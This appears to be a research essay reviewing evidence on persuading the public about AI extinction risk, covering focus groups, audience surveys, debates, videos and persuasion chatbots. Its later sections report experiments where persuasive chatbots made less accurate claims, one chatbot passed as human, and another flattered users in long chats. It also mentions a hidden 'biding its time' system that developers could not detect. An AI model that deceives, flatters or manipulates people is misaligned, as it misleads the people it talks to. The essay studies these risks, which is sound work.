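However, the firm also made other changes to the August script. It added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the old or new version, and its summary omits the number of participants and their dial scores. Its claim that the Hugging Face story had a "sizable persuasive effect" is therefore based on impressions from a few evenings of discussion.

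The evidence for the order is weaker still. Engagious decided before the first session to begin with present concerns, and it doesn't describe any group that heard about extinction first. The groups can show that people followed the sequence and found it believable, but not that another order would have failed.

Focus groups have other limits. People hear one another's answers, so one confident speaker can influence the whole room. A few dozen people can't show how common an opinion is nationally, and a dial records approval that may fade by the time participants get home. Groups are much better at revealing why people object. Some liberals worried that companies would flout new rules or that officials would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A campaigner could address that question in the next draft of the message.

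Engagious also tested an optimistic script that opposed AI regulation, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Campaigners should be careful about taking comfort from this, because the script may have been a poor one, and promising such benefits is different from arguing that AI won't cause extinction. A sceptic's best reply to the third step would have been a harder test.

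Participants in the July groups supported all six of the government measures they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who mainly wants those measures may not need to convince people of the extinction risk first.

### Speaking to conservatives

Conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals about China and other countries getting advanced chips. Some of the men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. In the Seismic ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner speaking to conservatives might therefore emphasise national security.

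Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and a conservative himself, went much further in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including staff from the Trump administration. Miller told them that superintelligence would ruin human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction but spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived, because he had found that many people thought extinction too speculative or too distant to worry about.

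He said that AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area, and that permanent unemployment would make families dependent on the state. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He called superintelligence a false god and ended by asking for a worldwide halt to its development.

Miller thought the talk had gone well, citing good questions, interest from conservative media and three days of useful conversations. But nobody surveyed the audience before and after, and people who choose to attend a session on AI and the American soul may already have misgivings about AI.

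One critic asked Miller whether it was manipulative to speak as if he shared the audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and now called himself an agnostic, and that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. But he thought many people in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion to reach believers. Another critic challenged his statement to the conference that people's p(doom) generally rises the more they know about AI. Miller conceded that he should have said "AI risks and AI safety" rather than just AI, which makes the claim much weaker.

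It isn't clear that conservatives need a separate argument. Both sides usually moved the same way in Coppock's experiments, and Engagious found that one sequence worked with both conservatives and liberals. Miller's approach may have helped mainly by getting him invited and heard. It could also do harm, because listeners who hear AI described as a project of Bay Area liberals learn which side to be on as well as what the danger is. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that if AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other party will turn against it.

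### Bans, regulation and standards

Conservatives in the Engagious groups accepted government action grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". This might suggest that a policy's name matters a great deal. Safe to Say, which offers talking points to AI campaigners, claims on its home page that changing "ban" to "standards" shifted support by 9 to 20 points in a study of 60,000 people. However, Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* attributes the result to the Potential Energy Coalition's research on climate messages, not AI.

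The coalition's 2023 survey of 57,968 people in 23 countries is the closest match, but none of the main findings listed in a summary by the Institute for Public Relations (IPR) concerns either word. Even if the figure is correct, it would describe how people talk about climate policy. Safe to Say's own tests can't supply the missing evidence, because it runs them on 17 simulated audiences and says this is not polling.

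AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of American voters in which 57% wanted to ban a local data centre if the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules. Support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. More generally, voters preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban by 66% to 21%.

These voters were choosing between different policies, so the 19-point fall is not an effect of wording. To measure the effect of wording, a pollster would have to describe the same rule to two random groups under different names. A rule against releasing any AI system that fails a safety test would work, since a campaigner could honestly call it either a ban or a standard.

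## Before-and-after studies of articles, videos, talks and debates

A ranking shows which message people prefer, but campaigners also want to know whether a message changes anyone's mind. The cheapest way to find out is to ask an audience a question, show it an article or a video, and ask again. Researchers can do this with material people already read and watch, such as newspaper columns and public lectures. But the studies of AI messages below had no control group, so they cannot show what caused the changes they recorded.

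### Does AI make the list?

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on the subject, tested ten articles and videos on 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 for each item. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years, starting with the most probable. They then read or watched the item and made the list again. The Observatory counted someone as more aware if AI entered the list or moved up it. Campaigners sometimes call the share of such people a conversion rate. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Otto (2023) reports shares from 26% to 64%, depending on the item, averaging 40%.

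The list measures whether AI comes to mind when people think about extinction. But participants wrote the second list right after an item about the dangers of AI, so it partly tested whether they had been paying attention. People can also put AI third without thinking it likely to cause extinction. A participant who replaces an asteroid strike with AI counts as converted even if she puts the chance of either at one in a million. But if she listed AI first from the start, she can't count as converted, even if her p(doom) rises from 5% to 50%.

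The Observatory also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, and counted people as more aware if they gave a higher figure the second time. It recorded a lower figure as "no effect". Vasco Grilo, commenting under the summary, objected that this hid any negative effects, and Otto replied that the full paper also covered average changes. The objection matters because people's answers fluctuate. In AI Impacts' main round, 20% of people raised their p(doom) and 15% lowered it. The Observatory's method would count this as a 20% success rate, although the group that lowered their estimate was nearly as large.

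The average probability rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the rise AI Impacts found after a page of argument. The articles and videos may have been more persuasive, but neither figure is adjusted for the change in a control group.

Nobody contacted the participants again to see whether the change lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory says that about half of such effects tend to persist, but that figure comes from earlier research. The Observatory had made the same claim about newspaper opinion pieces in a report on its work in 2021.

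Videos raised the probability by 4.8 points more than articles did. But there were only three videos: one with Elon Musk, one with the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning. The seven articles included a Dutch column asking politicians in The Hague for a more ambitious digital agenda, so the difference could come from the content rather than the format. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two formats in two large randomised experiments. Video made people more likely to believe that an event had happened, but was only slightly more persuasive than text.

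The CNN clip seems to have done especially well. Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation might explain it. Another commenter replied that most of the clip was an interview with a documentary maker, James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. One clip with 50 viewers is too little evidence to settle the question.

### Seven items in April 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 for each item. It also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

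| Item | AI entered or rose in the list | Rise in average probability | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing experiments | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | not given | about 4 points | 1.3 |
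| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But the sample may not have been a fair audience for Fox. Peter Wildeford warned in a comment that people on Prolific, where the Observatory recruited its participants, are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Fox video also had a different message from Yudkowsky's call to shut AI development down, as it showed the White House responding to concerns about AI.

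Chance could explain most of the gap between the best and worst items in the first column. The gap was about 22 points, and if all seven items had worked equally well, with 50 people each, it would still typically have been about 19. These results therefore give a campaigner little basis for choosing between *The Economist* and CNN. In the first study the gap was 38 points, which is too wide for chance alone to explain.

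The items also rank differently from column to column. The Fox video led few people to add AI to their lists and raised concern least, but it raised the mean probability about as much as *The Economist* did. The Observatory noticed that the median had changed little for the Fox video, so a few people who gave much higher numbers may have pulled the mean up.

Participants also became more favourable to a pause. The Existential Risk Observatory reported in a second post that the share who said AI laboratories should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government moratorium, if the laboratories did not act, rose from 22% to 35%. Among participants who watched the CNN and CNBC videos, which were themselves arguments for a pause, 54% favoured the voluntary pause. So participants may have been agreeing with a proposal they had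 just heard an expert recommend, whether or not the risk of extinction convinced them.

Repeating the test today might give a lower conversion rate even with equally persuasive material, because fewer people would be left to convert. The share of Americans who listed AI before seeing any material was 7% in the first study and 34% by August 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory calls this a rough measurement and puts little weight on the 34% figure alone.

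### Asking people how much they changed

Noah Wilson surveyed his readers only after they had read the text. 79% reported more concern, including 21% who said "much more", but he had no earlier answers to compare these with. A reader who has worried about AI for years may say "more concerned" to mean that she agrees with the text, and another may be thinking of that week's news.

Wilson also misread one of his statistics. He reported a Cohen's f of 0.228 for concern and took this as evidence that the texts had moderately increased it. Cohen's f compares the differences between groups with the spread of answers within each group, and his groups were the readers of the four texts. If all four texts had raised everyone's concern by the same large amount, f would have been zero. The 0.228 therefore measures how much the texts differed in their effect, and he had already found that this difference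 could be due to chance.

The text that explained instrumental convergence had the lowest average for concern, at 1.24 on Wilson's scoring, compared with 1.88 for the story about gradual loss of control. This counts slightly against the theory that sceptics mainly need to learn the concepts, but each text had only 25 readers. The text on expert opinion told readers that the more people know about AI, the more they worry about catastrophe, a claim that Miller had to narrow.

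Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 of his participants, or about $1.57 each. Adding a question beforehand and a control group of 80 would have cost only about $125 more.

### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. On 11 March 2026 he summarised the book's case at Harvard in about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin raised common objections, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Soares then took questions from the audience for another 13 minutes.

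*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two anonymous surveys of the event's audience. Of about 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and 89 could be matched across both. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the average, calculated from the ranges' midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 matched people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

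The people who had heard least about the subject moved most.

| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. This pattern is what one would expect if the arguments persuade people who are new to them. But the 60% is nine of 15 people, with a 95% Wilson interval of 36% to 80%, and the 20% of experts who moved down were two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, although they call the evidence for a downward trend weak.

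They also asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose views the talk had shaken might well have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, while people it had not persuaded might have overestimated it. Either error would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are. Asking the question in the first survey would have prevented this.

Hardly anyone in the audience was a sceptic in the usual sense. They had come to hear about a book with *Everyone Dies* in its title, and 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement. In other surveys, 70% of American voters agreed with it in July 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. After the event, 96% of the audience agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%. A campaigner can't tell from these figures how the same evening would go with 180 people who thought the subject was nonsense.

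Soares was judging the effect of his own talk about his own book, and his co-author had been on stage with him, but they reported their method in detail and listed most of its weaknesses. Anonymous polling would have made it easier to disagree with the speaker, but the audience still knew what answer he hoped for. Half of the people who attended are also missing from the comparison. If the 40 who completed only the first survey had left with their views unchanged, the average rise among everyone who started would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

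### What 3,734 to 1 means

Kestin and Soares give the rise in p(doom) a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which sounds close to proof. A likelihood ratio compares how well two explanations predict the same data. Here the calculation ignores the 54 people who stayed put and treats the other 35 as coin tosses, of which 29 came up "higher". One explanation is that the coin was fair. The other is that it was biased by exactly the amount observed, so that "higher" came up 29 times in 35:

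(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The ratio is as large as it can be, because the second explanation was chosen to fit the result after the result was known. Giving every possible bias equal prior weight lowers the ratio to about 588 to 1, which still rules out chance for practical purposes.

The ratio can't be used to tell why more people moved up than down. Soares's arguments may have convinced them, or an hour spent thinking only about the danger may have made it seem larger. They may also have picked up the mood of the room, or liked the speaker and wanted to be kind. Each of these explanations predicts more upward than downward movement and, when fitted to the same 35 people, beats the fair coin by the same 3,734 to 1. Ten times as many people moving in the same proportions would make the ratio astronomical but would not favour one explanation over another.

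A control group could help separate the effect of a talk from other causes of change. If more people want to attend than the hall can hold, the organisers can allocate seats by lottery and send the same survey to those who miss out. They could also give some of the winners an equally engaging talk on another subject, to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of attending an event.

### Keeping score at a debate

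In a debate, the audience at least hears both sides. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a series held in Toronto, debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained votes won. The first vote was reportedly 67% to 33% in favour, and 92% of the audience said they might change their minds.

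The sceptics won the Munk Debate on AI, but accounts differ on the margin. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of 3% against the motion. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives the sceptics a gain of 4%. According to another account, support for the motion fell from 67% to 61%, and the voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers had to ask for the second vote by email.

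If so, the second vote may not have come from the same people as the first. For example, 670 people in an audience of 1,000 might support the motion and 330 oppose it. If 300 of the supporters and 170 of the opponents answer the email, measured support falls from 67% to 64%, and the sceptics win by three points even though nobody has changed their mind.

Munk Debates also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3% was the net swing, which can be much smaller than the share of people who switched. The fall from 67% to 64% could mean that 3% of the audience changed sides, or that 18% went one way and 15% went the other. In the second case, both sides persuaded many people, and a third of the audience changed its mind. Based on the totals alone, anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience could have switched, and finding the actual share would require a record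 of how each person voted before and after the debate.

When the side that gains the most votes wins, audience members have a reason to vote tactically. A supporter of LeCun and Mitchell could vote for the motion at the start and against it at the end, and would be counted as someone they had persuaded. In a hall of 1,000, 30 people doing this would produce a swing of three points. Perhaps nobody did, but a few tactical voters could distort a result this small.

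A yes-or-no vote is a blunt measure of belief in any case. One listener may vote yes because he thinks a 1% risk is a threat, while another wants to see 50% first. If the debate moves someone's p(doom) from 60% to 20%, she may well vote the same way twice. The Munk result is compatible with AI Impacts' first round, in which people lowered their estimates after reading brief counterarguments, but it adds very little to it. (Debates with accelerationists raise further problems, because the two sides may agree about the risk and disagree about what to do.)

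### A book, a film and 8.9 million views

The Harvard survey measured the effect of an hour-long event, so it doesn't show how reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at home affects people. Readers spend far longer with the argument and see only the objections included in the book. They also choose to read it, whereas a randomised test would have to pay people to do so.

The figures that campaigners publish for films and videos mostly measure reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, had been viewed 5.8 million times on YouTube. It described a wider drive by some people in AI safety to persuade the public that superintelligence could end civilisation. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, founded a research group and then decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people to explain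 it. The trailer's view count doesn't measure how many viewers went on to see the film, or what they believed before watching the trailer.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has published much fuller figures for its YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatised a scenario called AI 2027. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. ChanaMessinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, reports 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours watched. The video cost roughly $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. A second video, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", drew 2.7 million views and cost 39 cents per hour watched.

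Watch time is a better measure than views, since the average viewer saw only 29% of the first video. Cost per hour of watch time is useful for comparing how cheaply two videos hold people's attention. But neither figure measures whether viewers changed their minds. ChanaMessinger says the team has no good data on who is watching or whether watching changes their behaviour, and when a reader asked what the videos were for, she called this the team's biggest open question.

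She thinks an hour of watching could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, so the equivalent of one reading hour would cost between 33 cents and $33. Some analysts have tried to compare AI safety channels more finely by multiplying the minutes watched by scores for the quality of the audience and the message. The analysts set those scores by their own judgement, so the result is less of a measurement than it appears.

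Likes made up 97.3% of the ratings on the first video, but this can't replace a before-and-after measurement, because the ratings come only from people who chose to watch the video and then chose to rate it. Some commenters accused both videos of fearmongering.

To get from reach to persuasion, one needs at least two more numbers:

people persuaded = people reached × treatment effect × share of the effect that lasts

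Suppose the video reached 5 million different people and raised the share who take extinction risk seriously by one percentage point, and half of that effect lasted. It would then have persuaded 25,000 people at a cost of $6.40 each. If the effect were a tenth of a point, the cost would be $64 each, and if it were zero, more views would not help. 80,000 Hours knows what the video cost and roughly how many people it reached. To decide whether to make another, it also needs to know the effect, which can be measured.

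Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a 3-point effect on p(doom) takes about 780 people, split into two groups, if they answer the question before and after. Even at ten times what Wilson paid per person, to allow for a video of about half an hour, the test would cost around $12,000, less than a tenth of the video's budget. Participants would be paid to watch to the end, but the average YouTube viewer left after about ten minutes, so some participants should see only the first ten minutes.

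## One-to-one conversation, with people and with chatbots

A video or an article answers the same objections for everyone, including objections that most people never had. In a conversation, a campaigner can ask what somebody thinks and reply to that. Campaigners have long done this in person, and some now use chatbots. Researchers have tested how well chatbots persuade people on other subjects, in experiments with tens of thousands of participants, but the campaigners' own measurements are very limited.

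### Finding what the listener is missing

Mikhail Samin runs two small non-profits that campaign on extinction risk from AI, and has practised such conversations with people ranging from Uber drivers to MPs' staff. In *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat from AI*, a post from November 2025, he advises campaigners to assume that the listener is intelligent and doubts the danger only because she is missing some fact or line of thought. The campaigner should work out what that is and tell her, rather than repeat whatever first convinced him. If he notices the conversation repeating itself, he should stop and work out why.

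Suppose that Ruth, the shopkeeper in the earlier example, tells her nephew that if AI ever turned nasty, somebody would switch it off. He has a speech ready about competition with China, but instead he asks her who would switch it off. "Whoever wrote it," she says. "They'd see it in the code." Now that he knows what she is missing, he explains that nobody writes a modern AI system line by line. Developers adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well, and they can't work out what most of the numbers do, so a system that was only biding its time might look fine to them. Ruth asks whether anyone can tell the difference. He says that researchers are working on it and that he doesn't know how close they are.

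His last answer follows Samin's advice on honesty, which is to use only valid arguments, admit uncertainty and take back anything that turns out not quite right. A campaigner who doesn't understand machine learning, and is worried mainly because famous researchers are worried, should say so.

The method assumes that the campaigner is right, because Samin describes the gap as one between what the listener knows and the real world. Some sceptics aren't missing anything obvious. Those in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project could explain instrumental convergence and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. A campaigner who met one of these sceptics might keep looking for a missing fact when the two of them actually disagreed about how fast the world usually changes.

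Samin thinks he is good at these conversations, though his evidence is informal. For example, a supporter commented on his Manifund funding page that he had changed her mind on many topics, often quickly, and he reported there that he had changed three out of four minds at an e/acc event.

### Starting from the listener's own views

Therapists use motivational interviewing to help people find their own reasons for changing. An interviewer might ask Ruth, a sceptic, how worried she is about AI on a scale from 0 to 10 and, if she says 2, ask why she didn't say 0. She might remember the week when the bank's computer froze her account and nobody at the branch could tell her why. The interviewer would then ask what she made of that, without offering any facts about AI. The theory is that people argue back when someone challenges their opinions, but have less reason to argue with something they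 have said themselves.

One reader thought that the website of Samin's chatbot, which answers doubts about extinction risk, should work more like this, because visitors become guarded when a site is plainly meant to convince them. Samin replied that telling visitors the site cared about their opinion would be misleading. He preferred to tell them that they were missing information that mattered to them.

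Campaign groups recommend starting with what the listener already cares about and then making an argument, which a motivational interviewer would not do. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises starting with shared values, such as wanting cars that don't blow up. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* suggests linking AI to the listener's existing causes, such as protecting the environment.

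A listener who agrees with a campaigner may have a different risk in mind. In 2026 a canvasser for a candidate with AI safety proposals expected voters to call AI a word predictor or a bubble, and was surprised by how readily they would discuss losing control of it. In the online discussion where the canvasser described this, someone objected that by "losing control" voters meant that companies and governments would misuse AI, and that most of them would not think of AI taking over. He compared the canvasser to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. The canvasser answered that UFO enthusiasts and astronomers could still form an alliance if both wanted better telescopes.

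This answer is reasonable if the aim is to win votes for safety measures, but it means the conversations are poor evidence of what people believe about extinction risk. Canvassers could learn more by asking voters what they think might happen and writing down the answer before explaining anything. Even then, they would hear only from people willing to talk to a stranger about politics.

It seems hard to make a chatbot start from the user's views. The reference site AISafety.info has a chatbot that, according to Stampy's AI Safety Info, searches a database of alignment research and summarises the results with citations. One of the people working on it wrote that they had not managed to make it curious about its users. Trying to do so tends to produce a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user says, and trying to prevent that tends to produce one that sticks to the view in its instructions.

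Samin admits that his chatbot sometimes becomes too agreeable in long conversations, but it can also be stubborn. When one user argued that building superintelligence was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that this was reason enough to stop, the chatbot kept trying to convince him that the sixth was loaded too.

### Twenty-four ratings

Samin (2025) announced the chatbot that October in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post earlier titled *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*. "X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people that AI threatens humanity's existence. Users type their doubts or counterarguments, and the chatbot replies using roughly 200,000 words of background material about AI safety. Samin considered about a third of its replies "basically perfect".

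After a reply, the chatbot asks users "How helpful was this?" on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and a mean of 4.46. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, one of Samin's non-profits, concluded on its website that users had on average "moved nearly halfway" towards having their minds completely changed.

The ratings don't support that claim, because the scale measures helpfulness at one end and persuasion at the other. A sceptic who found the explanation clear but wrong might give it a 6 for clarity or a 0 for failing to convince him. At least one person who answered 0 was already convinced and just wanted to learn more. Leaving him out would raise the mean to 4.65. But some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, which Samin found suspicious because they presumably hadn't changed their minds either. They probably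 meant that the chatbot explained things well, and other users may have meant the same.

The scale also cannot record that someone became less worried. If a chatbot made ten people more worried, who answered 5, and ten others less worried to the same degree, who answered 0, the average score would be 2.5, although the group as a whole had not moved.

Samin's main concern was that the people who rate a reply may not be typical of the chatbot's users. On their joint site, AIGSI × AISGF, his organisations treat ratings from people who arrived through untargeted advertisements as more representative. These ratings had the same median and a higher mean, and are probably more useful than ratings from forum readers who already agree with him. But only about 5% of the people who see even his better advertisements click on them, and those who then type in a question and rate the answer are a small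 and unusually interested part of the public.

One commenter pointed out that a rating of 10 might not mean that anyone had been persuaded, and Samin replied that 10 was labelled as meaning this and that users' written comments made him optimistic. Another commenter, who had worked on the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, suggested recruiting people on Prolific and asking them to list likely causes of extinction before and after using the chatbot. The Observatory had used about 300 people and found this affordable. Samin called it a great idea and said he would look into Prolific.

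Samin doesn't seem to have published such a test. No post title on his LessWrong profile up to the end of June 2026 suggests one, and in May 2026 his organisations' site was still using the helpfulness ratings as evidence that "people are convinced". He may have run a test without reporting it. He had acknowledged on his funding page that he didn't know how far his advertisements changed minds in the long term, and that measuring this properly would take a bigger budget.

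The proposed test would also have needed a control group. If half of the 300 people discussed an unrelated topic with a similar chatbot, and everyone gave a p(doom) before and after, the test could reliably detect an effect of about 5 points under the assumptions used earlier. This would be enough if the chatbot moved people halfway to a completely different opinion.

### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

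Randomised experiments on other subjects give good reason to think that a chatbot can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants spent an average of nine minutes discussing one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position. The most persuasive model moved people by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

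The researchers also varied the models and their instructions, to find out what made a conversation more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 points |
| Choosing replies predicted to persuade, in open-source models | +2.3 points |
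| The same technique in leading companies' models | +0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then used the reply with the highest prediction. This made a small open-source model, which anyone could run cheaply, about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign group would therefore not need the newest or largest model to build a persuasive chatbot.

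Facts seem to be a large part of the explanation. One version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when instructed to use information, and it then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight persuasive strategies tested, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two gentler strategies did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

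But as Hackenburg and colleagues made the models more persuasive, the models' claims became less accurate, perhaps because a model told to give many facts runs out of true ones.

Samin might expect knowledge of the individual to make a difference of more than 0.4 points. In one version of the experiment, the model received the person's opinion and written reasons before the conversation, which is close to what Samin wants a campaigner to find out. However, the models without this information could still learn from what people typed. The experiment measured only the advantage of knowing someone's reasons in advance, so it doesn't show that answering those reasons is unimportant.

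Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches more directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they randomly assigned about 3,700 Americans to control groups or to a GPT-4 message or conversation arguing against their views on immigration or school education. One group read a generic message, a second read a message tailored to their background and politics, a third had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case, and a fourth had a motivational interview.

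The generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument all had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on views about immigration. The researchers had expected the motivational interview to do best and the generic message to do worst. The significant effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points between approaches.

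Argyle and colleagues found conversation no more persuasive than a single message, while Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41% to 52% more persuasive. Hackenburg's conversations used newer models and were probably longer, since Argyle's took a few minutes at most. A nine-minute conversation also contains far more facts than a 200-word message, so it may be more persuasive even if none of the facts answer the listener's own objection. Researchers could test whether answering people's own objections matters by having some people talk to the chatbot and others read the transcript of a stranger's conversation. Both groups would see the same amount of argument, but only the first would get replies to their own doubts.

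The poor performance of chatbots that interview people does not mean that Ruth's nephew should stop asking her questions. Ruth may care whether he is listening because he is her nephew, and Argyle and colleagues suggest that personal bonds or face-to-face contact could make a difference that their experiments missed.

Chatbots are at least as persuasive as people in some settings. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot matched a video of a human advocate, and it did about equally well whether it said it was an AI or claimed to be human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers changed attitudes by 6.9 points, and the AI changed them by 5.9 points more.

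The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI persuaded them to give almost 15 pence more than the canvassers did. Donating is an action, even when the sums are small, so AI can affect more than survey answers. But the canvassers had to persuade people in writing, which may not be their strength, so the result doesn't show whether the AI would outperform canvassers speaking to people in person.

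The most durable changes came from conversations about conspiracy theories. Nieman Lab describes an experiment in which Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about either their favourite conspiracy theory or a neutral topic. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the study involved 2,190 Americans, and that belief fell by an average of 20% and stayed lower for at least two months. Fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the AI's claims to be true.

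### What carries over to extinction risk

These experiments measured policy opinions, belief in conspiracies and donations, and nobody seems to have published a randomised test of whether a chatbot changes p(doom). A good chatbot would probably have some effect, since chatbots have shifted opinions on hundreds of other issues, but the size of the effect is hard to guess. People who have hardly thought about AI should be easier to persuade than the many people with settled views on immigration. But someone can support a tax after hearing one good reason for it, whereas believing that AI will probably kill everyone requires a much bigger change in how they see the world.

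The conspiracy results may be a particularly poor guide here. A chatbot can answer a conspiracy believer's specific claims with established facts because the claims concern a past event that people have investigated. It can also give facts about AI, such as how developers train it or what went wrong in a recent incident. But the disputed steps in the argument for extinction risk concern what goals future systems will have and whether people will be able to stop them, which no one can look up. A chatbot that relies on supplying information may therefore have fewer relevant facts to use and be more likely to invent some.

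Getting people to use a chatbot is a separate problem. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but thought the ordinary methods were much easier to expand. Samin pays about ten cents for each click on an advertisement. To compare his cost with theirs, he would need to know how many clicks led to a conversation and how many conversations changed a mind.

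Researchers would also need to test the chatbot on firm sceptics. Most of the public probably haven't heard the usual replies to their first objection, but the chatbot may soon run out of answers for an AI researcher who has heard those replies for years.

### Could a chatbot persuade people of a falsehood?

Two days after the first announcement, Ian Turner asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether Samin's approach depended on being right, or whether someone could use it to convince people that vaccines were dangerous. If it works equally well for true and false claims, the fact that it has persuaded somebody is no evidence that the claim is true. In terms of odds:

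odds afterwards = odds before × P(persuaded if true) / P(persuaded if false)

Suppose a chatbot would persuade 40% of people whether its claim was true or false. The fraction is then 1, so learning that it has persuaded someone shouldn't change the odds. If it would persuade 40% of people of a true claim but only 20% of a false one, the fraction is 2, and an onlooker who had given the claim a 10% chance should raise that to about 18%. This calculation covers only the fact that someone was persuaded. Ruth can still examine the arguments and check the facts, which may be good evidence whoever presents them.

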